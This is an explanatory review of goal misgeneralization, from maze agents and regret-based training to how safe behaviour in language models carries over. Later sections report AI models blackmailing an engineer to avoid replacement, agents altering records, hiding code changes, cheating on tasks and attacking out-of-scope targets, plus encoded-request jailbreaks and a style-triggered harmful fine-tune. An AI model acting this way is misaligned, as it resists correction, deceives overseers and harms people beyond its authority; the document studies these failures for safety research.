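Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. There must be a proxy that goes with the intended objective in training but comes apart from it in the test environment.

Goal misgeneralization is most likely when training varies what the agent needs for its skills but not what would reveal its goal. In CoinRun, the training levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. If the agent had trained on only one level, it might have memorised a sequence of jumps and failed as soon as the obstacles changed. If the coin had moved as freely as the obstacles, running to the end would have scored badly and training would have discouraged it.

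The two conditions are not sufficient, because the cheese network met both and still went to the cheese at most of the forks where it had a choice.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which skill cannot fail. A simple program, not a neural network, books flights for Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are -1, -5 and -3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The program searches for any weights that would reproduce her past choices and happens to find 1, -5 and 2. The first three flights in this table are from one of her past choices, and the last two are invented.

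| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: the one Alice took | 7 | 0 | Yes | -10 | 9 |
| Past choice: alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | -12 | 1 |
| Past choice: alternative | 8 | 1 | No | -13 | 3 |
| New choice: cheap day flight | 4 | 0 | No | -4 | 4 |
| New choice: expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | Yes | -12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights explain why Alice took the first flight. Her dislike of stops outweighed everything else, so her choice revealed little about price or night flights. When both new flights are direct, the program books the expensive night flight, which is worse for her. It always finds the flight with the highest score, however unusual the list, so only its goal can be wrong.

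The game agents are less extreme, but the researchers also chose tests in which skill would survive. Shah and colleagues required each of their main examples to have skills that visibly carried over, and some other task at which the system scored nearly perfectly. A system that lost its skills in the new environment would not have qualified, so the examples can't show how often skill fails first or how often only the goal fails. They do show that a goal can fail while skill survives, in several games and with different learning algorithms.

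Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, since they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. They suggest a more systematic study that would vary features that never changed during training and count what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. If researchers also counted capability failures, they could say which failure is more common for a given agent, though the answer would depend on which features they chose to vary.

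## What decides which goal an agent carries into a new environment?

Langosco and colleagues' two conditions explain when a wrong goal can arise, but they don't predict whether it will. Two later studies changed how agents were trained and measured which goal they pursued in new mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied how often training included levels where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy require different behavior. Brown and Young varied what an agent had previously learned to pursue.

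### Why ordinary training neglects rare levels

Suppose a mouse trains in mazes, and 99 per cent of them have the cheese in the top left corner. The other 1 per cent are distinguishing levels, with the cheese somewhere else. Ordinary training draws levels at random from this mix and maximises the average return. If the return on each level is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages at most 0.01 less than a perfect mouse.

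The problem is easier to see in terms of regret. A policy's regret in a single level is the highest return any policy could get in that level minus the return the policy actually gets.

The table compares two invented mice. One takes the shortest path to the corner, no matter where the cheese is. The other always goes to the cheese but dawdles a little.

| Mouse | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Worst regret |
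|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast corner-seeker | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Slow cheese-seeker | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training favours the corner-seeker, because being slightly faster in the common levels, where the cheese is in the corner, outweighs failing completely in the rare levels where it isn't. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the corner-seeker will do far worse.

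*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this as a theorem. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in the new environment and clearly suboptimal for the intended goal. The proof uses the table's reasoning that pursuing the proxy loses no return in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so the average loss is at most α. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy. Whether it does depends on inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out.

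### Choosing levels by regret

The proposed remedy is to let a second algorithm, the adversary, choose the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. While the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of them. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and the adversary selects others. Ideally, this produces a minimax regret policy, whose regret in its worst level is as small as possible.

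Choosing the levels with the lowest scores did not work when the researchers tried it. The adversary mostly collected mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up about 80 per cent of its levels for most training mixes, compared with 18 per cent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The mouse learned nothing from them and became bad at ordinary mazes too. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a level that no policy can solve.

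A second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε, however common distinguishing levels become. The guarantee covers lost skill as well as wrong goals, since both cause regret.

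It also depends on strong assumptions. The adversary has to be able to find or build distinguishing levels, although nobody needs to tell it what the proxy is, and the reward has to be correct in those levels. The adversary also has to find the levels with the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of this.

The agent must also be able to tell which level it is in. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can do well in both, so some regret always remains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how the adversary then keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall. This leaves the agent little incentive to improve in other levels, even if it could do much better there.

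### How rare is too rare?

The researchers tested this in three simulated games on 13 × 13 grids. In the first, the proxy was the top left corner. In the second, the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with few keys in ordinary levels and few chests in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100 per cent.

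In the corner game and in Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough, and in the coin game, 2 per cent sharply reduced failures.

The regret-based methods worked with rarer distinguishing levels. One method stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving walls. In the corner game, both worked when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it a program that calculated the highest possible return in each level. It then performed well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its alterations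 could create them.

Researchers usually don't have such a program, so they treat the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible. This can hide the failure that the adversary is meant to find. If an agent always wastes time collecting keys, its best return so far will be low, and so will its estimated regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

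The researchers also scored the agents on the proxy to rule out poor navigation as the cause of their failures. In the two cheese games, agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish, and all the agents did well in ordinary levels. Keys and Chests had no clean proxy reward, so the researchers counted the keys an agent carried. There were only three chests to open, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent valued keys too highly. The new levels had the same kind of walls as the old ones, so the agents' navigation skills still applied.

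The 1 and 10 per cent thresholds are not fixed, because how much evidence an agent needs against a proxy depends on how noticeable the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent received each maze as a stack of grids, one of which marked the cheese and six of which marked the dish. The researchers repeated the dish to make the agent more likely to learn it as a proxy. When only one grid marked the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels.

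More training helped a little. When 0.1 per cent of the levels in the dish game were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When those levels were rarer, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not achieve what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### Goals left over from earlier training

A regret-seeking adversary can correct a goal only while training continues. Brown and Young studied how the goals that remain when training ends depend on the order in which an agent learned them.

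The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve had one stage of training, each with a different target that combined one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The other 96 were copies of those twelve that had a second stage of training with one of eight red or black targets. The test objects added green and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

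With so many pairs, an agent's choices might have followed no pattern at all, since its training had never asked it to choose between two objects. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>-(score of A - score of B)</sup>).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. An agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A would not fit any set of scores.

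Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object agents would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of those pairs. This average excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents' choices in unfamiliar situations were therefore mostly coherent.

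An agent could rank objects consistently without having a goal in any rich sense, because it found some easier to see. Episodes in which the agent reached neither object are also hard to interpret, because the scores don't distinguish a lack of interest from getting lost. Brown and Young's evidence that skill survived is therefore weaker than the evidence from the proxy scores in the mouse experiments.

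### Shape, persistence and blocking

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as "red", by averaging its scores for all the objects with that feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. But the pattern varied between targets. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

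Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred colour, while Brown and Young's preferred shape. These results don't conflict, because neither is a general law. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the colour preference largely to an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Brown and Young used different images and shapes, and they attribute the shape preference to their type of network, which is known to favour shape when it classifies pictures. They trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, so an individual agent could be an outlier, but the averages over many sequences are more reliable.

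Goals from the first stage of training often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds highly, although the second stage never rewarded it for either. Agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more of the test objects.

When the two targets shared a feature, the first stage could block learning in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more strongly than before but valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new target by going to red things, so training put little pressure on it to learn about crosses. Agents often valued crosses much more if they trained on the red cross first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the targets shared no features.

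Blocking can be hard to notice during training. An agent's reward usually dropped when its target changed, then recovered quickly. In some sequences, it didn't drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new target. Designers who wanted the agent to seek crosses might mistake this steady reward for fast learning when the agent had learned almost nothing about crosses.

### Predicting an agent's goals from its training

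Brown and Young also tried to predict each agent's preferences from its list of training targets. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them:

1. All ten numbers start at the same slightly negative value, so the simulated agent has a mild tendency to pursue nothing.
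2. A grid of 55 fitted values, the saliency matrix, converts the ten numbers into a value for each feature. It makes some features easier to learn than others and allows training on one to affect the value of another. An object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value.
3. The chance of reaching object A before object B is e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup> + 1), where *a* and *b* are the objects' values. The 1 stands for reaching neither.
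4. For each stage of training, the simulation takes 100 small steps. Each step changes the ten numbers in the direction that most improves the chance of reaching the target, with a bonus for randomness that stops the target's value from growing for ever.
5. A second stage starts from wherever the first one ended.
6. Brown and Young compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, then adjust the saliency matrix, the starting value and the size of the bonus to reduce the error. All the agents share these 57 settings.

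In a simplified version that can be worked out by hand, all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, and each stage ends when the target's value reaches 1. Each stage then makes up the target's shortfall from 1 by adding equal amounts to the values of its colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
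| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, so the cross shape gains 0.25 instead of 0.5. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. In the last row, the targets have nothing in common, so the first stage doesn't interfere with the second and the order makes no difference. The Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning explains in much the same way why an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward.

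In the second row, the red diamond is worth 1.25 and the red cross only 1, so this simplified agent would slightly prefer its old target to the one it trained on most recently. It never had to choose between them in its second stage of training. If the maze in that stage had also contained an unrewarded red diamond, the value of the diamond shape would have fallen and that of the cross would have risen under Brown and Young's equations. Such a maze serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level in the mouse experiments.

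The full model's predictions were good but not perfect. Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and observed choices, so lower numbers mean a better fit. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting equal chances for every outcome. It did almost as well on training sequences left out of the fitting (0.153). The best possible score for any model that adds up feature values was 0.125, but reaching it would require fitting each agent separately. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than assuming equal chances did (0.185 against 0.378).

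Across the whole data set, the model correctly identified the preferred object in about 88 per cent of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version given only the last target managed 77 per cent, so earlier training matters. But a version that treated both stages as simultaneous managed 87 per cent. On average, then, knowing what an agent trained on helps predict its preferences far more than knowing the order. Order does have an effect, but mainly in sequences that share a feature.

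### From mazes to larger systems

These experiments support the conclusion that we cannot tell from good training performance alone which goal a system will pursue elsewhere, and this should hold for larger systems too. The fast corner-seeker and an agent that had learned to seek red instead of crosses would both look successful to their designers in training.

The specific numbers don't carry over to other systems. A threshold of 10 per cent depends on the game, the algorithm and how noticeable the proxy is, and we can't predict a language model's preferences from an agent's preference for crosses. Brown and Young's model also relies on a short list of features whose values are added together, and nobody has such a list for a large system. The possibility that early goals persist is still relevant to language models, which also go through several stages of training.

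Regret-based training would be difficult to apply even to Alice's scheduling assistant, because its adversary would have to generate a scenario like a pandemic before one happened. The adversary would also need a measure of how satisfied Alice could be with the best possible arrangement.

If the assistant's reward were wrong in that situation, the adversary could make the assistant's behavior worse. For example, if the reward mistakenly favored restaurant bookings during a pandemic, an assistant that sensibly arranged video calls would have high regret. The adversary would then present it with more pandemics until it learned to book restaurants.

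*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that the method should improve as systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding rare situations that expose a wrong goal. This is plausible for situations that the simulator can produce and the reward scores correctly. But a better search can't fix errors in the reward or find situations that the simulator can't represent.

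## Does safe behaviour in language models carry over as far as skill?

Developers train a language model to answer questions, write code and follow instructions, and also to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Users then send it requests unlike any in its training. To find out whether its safe behaviour carries over to these requests as well as its skill does, researchers have to measure both on the same model, because a model that can't understand a request won't give a harmful answer to it.

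Researchers measure skill and alignment more crudely in language models than in agents in mazes. For language models, they usually measure skill by exam scores and alignment by how rarely a model does something specific that its developers tried to prevent. Avoiding that behaviour is only a small part of what the developers intended.

### Familiar requests in an unfamiliar form

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's behaviour on test items in their original form and in an unfamiliar form that keeps their meaning. It measures skill with exam questions on general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, and alignment by counting how many harmful requests a model answers. Each test has 100 items.

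GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, could not handle the new form at first. It scored zero on every exam and gave no harmful answers, so a safety test alone would have made it look safe. Once it could handle the new form, its exam scores were within 10 percentage points of its scores on ordinary inputs, but it answered 74.3 per cent of harmful requests in the new form, compared with 13.3 per cent in ordinary form.

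The table covers the five models that had further training to handle the new form. Each cell gives the percentage for ordinary inputs, then the percentage for the new form.

| Model | General knowledge | School science | Arithmetic | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
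| Gemma-7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

Mistral's rate of harmful answers hardly changed, probably because it already answered most harmful requests in ordinary form. Qwen kept only part of its skill, losing 70 points in arithmetic. Some of the other scores also overstate how much skill was retained. Gemma's 28 per cent on general knowledge, for example, is little better than guessing between four options.

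Two other commercial models handled the new form with no change to their weights. Google's Gemini 3 Flash stayed within 8 points of its ordinary exam scores, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3 to 43 per cent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose only from 0 to 12 per cent. Its general-knowledge score also fell, which Li and colleagues attribute to a more reserved way of answering multiple-choice questions.

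The further training of the five models in the table included some harmful material, which could explain part of the rise. To check, Li and colleagues trained Llama3-8B without harmful material. It then answered 40.3 per cent of harmful requests in the new form and 1.7 per cent in ordinary form, while its exam scores in the two forms differed by less than 4 points. The harmful material therefore widened the gap but was not its only cause. The further training also changed how models behaved on ordinary inputs. GPT-4.1 mini's general-knowledge score dropped from 79.3 to 62.7 per cent and its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 13.3 per cent, so its row in the table describes a modified version of the model OpenAI released.

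Li and colleagues do not treat skill and harm as comparable on one scale. A rough alternative is to compare the shares of its test score and its safe responses that each model kept. GPT-4.1 mini kept 85 per cent of its general-knowledge score but only 30 per cent of its safe responses. Qwen lost more of its arithmetic than its safety, keeping 6 per cent of its arithmetic score and 34 per cent of its safe responses. These shares depend on the test items, since harder exam questions might have shown a larger loss of skill.

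The models may have failed to recognise that requests in the new form were harmful, or they may have recognised this and answered anyway. Either way, they understood the requests well enough to answer them. The new form also affected behaviour other than refusals. GPT-4.1 mini sided with the user against the correct answer in 70.3 per cent of cases, up from 56 per cent, and gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions about people in 28.7 per cent, up from 7.3 per cent.

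Harmful answers do not always require much skill. When Li and colleagues corrupted the new form, two kinds of corruption eventually reduced both exam scores and harmful answers to almost nothing. Under a third kind, Llama3-8B scored nearly zero on the exams but still answered 36 per cent of harmful requests. A model may need only a partial grasp of a harmful request to produce a harmful reply, whereas an exam question has one right answer.

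### New languages

Changing the language is a more natural test, since people use these models all over the world and most alignment work is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may behave safely in English but not in other languages, and introduces a dataset for training and testing refusals in 12 European languages.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. It measures how much safer the training makes a model, and how often a judge prefers the answer of the version without safety training, mostly on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In most of the other languages, the judge preferred the version without safety training more often than in English. In many of those languages the training also improved safety less,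 so safety and usefulness suffered together. But the judge's preferences may largely reflect needless refusals rather than lost skill. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program may still know how.

Safe behaviour can also carry over well between languages. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthened refusals by making a small change to a model's weights, calculated from prompts in one language. A change calculated from English prompts substantially increased refusals of harmful requests in Arabic in every model tested, and a change calculated from Arabic prompts did the same for requests in English.

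*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines refusal directions, the patterns in a model's internal activity associated with refusing, in languages including Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions taken from languages in which the model was at least partly aligned worked in many others, but those from languages in which it was strongly misaligned did not work reliably in any. How far refusals carry over may therefore depend on how well training established them in the original language.

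### From conversation to action

Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, but the models could also work as agents, using tools to do things like read and send a company's email. In Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment, a model works for an invented company, learns that it is about to be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. It could find compromising information in the emails and use it, but its good conduct in conversation had not carried over to its work as an agent.

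Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in three tests of misconduct. Its average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

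In another set of examples, which was much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its conduct. Training on examples close to a test can produce a model that passes the test without being much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

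Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar transfer with Qwen models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Midtraining comes between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of general text, and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. They midtrained the models on documents that discuss a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned them on short conversations with a single user message.

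With midtraining on documents, misconduct in agent tests fell from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning reduced it to 48 and 14 per cent respectively. With many more of those conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining as with it, so midtraining may add little when later training is extensive.

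A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the documents. Two models learned the same preferences between cheeses from the same conversations. One had trained on documents that justified the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that justified them by pro-American values. On unrelated topics, the first model preferred cheaper things and the second took more pro-American positions. The conversations, like the coin's position at the end of every level, were consistent with more than one goal, and the documents determined which goal each model learned.

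The agent tests measure only misconduct, so a model that had become worse at using its tools, or too cautious to act at all, would also do well on them. The tests show that safe behaviour can carry over from conversation to action, but not whether it carries over as far as skill does. Progress on these tests also doesn't rule out other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic has since described new failures in simulated deployments on its Alignment Science Blog, in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript.

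### How firmly does a taught motive hold?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence a model's motives from the start of its training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. About 1 per cent of one model's text was invented documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a harmful one that would help it towards many possible goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

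Training on the documents reduced harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Harmful choices also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, so the effect extended beyond the situations in the documents. A difference remained after both models had the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made the harmful choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the extra documents.

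The loss of skill was small but uneven. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when in training the documents appeared. The model trained on them throughout dropped from 85 to 74 per cent on easy science questions but stayed at 62 per cent on following instructions. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models were also too weak to work as agents, so the questions measured only what they would choose to do.

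*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily later training can override a learned motive. In the main experiment, the model GLM-4.5-Air decides which trading ship to send on a voyage, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by maximising profit. After midtraining on documents about the charter, it learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that the motives conflicted and the model learned to choose profit. It then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

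Those 164 examples play the same role as the distinguishing levels in the mouse experiments. The effect also works in reverse. When midtraining taught the model to maximise profit and 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, profitable choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent. A small amount of data might therefore also repair a bad motive, if developers know which situations to include.

Talking to the models did not reveal the change. The charter-trained model knew the rules, and claimed to prefer them to profit, about as often with the conflicting examples as without them. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model that no longer followed the charter still sometimes quoted it in its written reasoning before choosing profit.

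Midtraining also had limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in the documents. Midtraining on these documents, rather than on unrelated text, raised compliance with the two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Both models fully learned the five rules that the fine-tuning demonstrated.

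Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of similar documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This does not necessarily conflict with Baines and colleagues' results, because Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught, whereas Baines and colleagues' 164 examples worked against it. Baines and colleagues also caution that AI companies may do midtraining differently.

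### Emergent misalignment

Further training changes the model instead of its inputs, but it can show how training on one topic affects behaviour on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not arise from training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

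This is not goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model was fine-tuned to give bad answers. Researchers were surprised by how far the bad behaviour spread.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also found an internal "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Narrow training may therefore change the character a model plays, which would affect its answers on every topic. Fine-tuning on about 200 benign examples reversed the effect of the insecure code, so by the brief-tuning test the model had kept the ability to behave well.

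Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. With longer training, the models became more misaligned and gave more incoherent answers. The researchers therefore studied the latest version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5 per cent of the time. This avoids mistaking incoherence for misalignment, but because it selects for models that stayed coherent, it can't show whether coherence or alignment usually degrades first.

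Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured misconduct and skill on the same models more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, on topics outside the fine-tuning data. For each kind, they calculated

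shift = (rate after - rate before) / (1 - rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. If a model was deceptive 60 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. The skill tests covered science questions, arithmetic and instruction following. The table gives averages over the datasets. Changes in skill and in the share of coherent answers are in percentage points.

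| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in skill | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | -6.7 | -23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | -1.7 | -11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | -26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | -14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | -5.9 | -16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | -12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | -0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | -0.1 |

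Six models stayed within 1.7 points of their original skill, and five of those six became more misaligned. Ministral had the largest shift toward misalignment, but lost skill may account for part of it, since some of the tests count wrong factual answers as misconduct. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much skill as Ministral but shifted much less, so lost skill can't explain the whole pattern. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift.

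The last column makes it harder to say that skill survived. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the exams after fine-tuning, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers when they calculated misconduct. If they had used coherence as their measure of skill, both safe behaviour and skill would have degraded in most of the models.

Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method altered fewer parts of its unusual architecture. Its result may therefore reflect the method more than the model's alignment. The researchers also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

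*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports the objection that training only on narrow data doesn't realistically represent full training, and that researchers should mix in benign data. But training data that isn't obviously bad can also cause problems. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on records of agent tasks that other models had carried out under benign instructions. The fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in 11.0 to 15.5 per cent of test runs, depending on which model had produced the records, compared with 4.6 per cent for the baseline. Its blackmail rate stayed close to zero.

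Good motives from earlier training do not reliably protect a model either. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution. Its scores on science knowledge and instruction following ended close to where they began. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the constitution's rule against harm, but only when requests came in a particular style.

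Halfway through this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of new requests in that style, compared with 82 per cent for a version that had never trained on the constitution. By the end, the two were about level. The constitution had affected how the model justified its answers more than whether it gave them. Of the constitution-trained model's harmful answers, 92 per cent followed reasoning in which it argued that its rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the other version.

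Some effects of the constitution training lasted. Reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks taught constitution-trained models to cheat on similar tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks.

### Predicting misalignment from training data

Brown and Young could predict much of what their maze agents would pursue from a list of the agents' training targets. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) attempted something similar for language models in *Alignment Forecasting*. They compiled more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of misconduct. They tested forecasters on the five most capable models and developed their own method using only weaker models and other datasets.

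They scored forecasters by the chance of giving a higher probability to a case where misconduct increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. Chen and colleagues' own method scored 0.801. It combines four numbers:

1. how often this kind of misconduct increases after fine-tuning in general
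2. how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards it
3. how broadly the dataset pushes a model towards misconduct of any kind
4. how often the model already behaves this way.

Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models or kinds of misconduct, so most of the useful information came from reading the training data. But the method predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, not open-ended behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used it to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually chose fewer bad options, but it was unclear whether they behaved any better in conversation.

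### Agents that exceed their authority

In at least two incidents in 2026, agents did skilled work outside the limits people had set for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khursheed and colleagues write that the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They also cite a case in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated.

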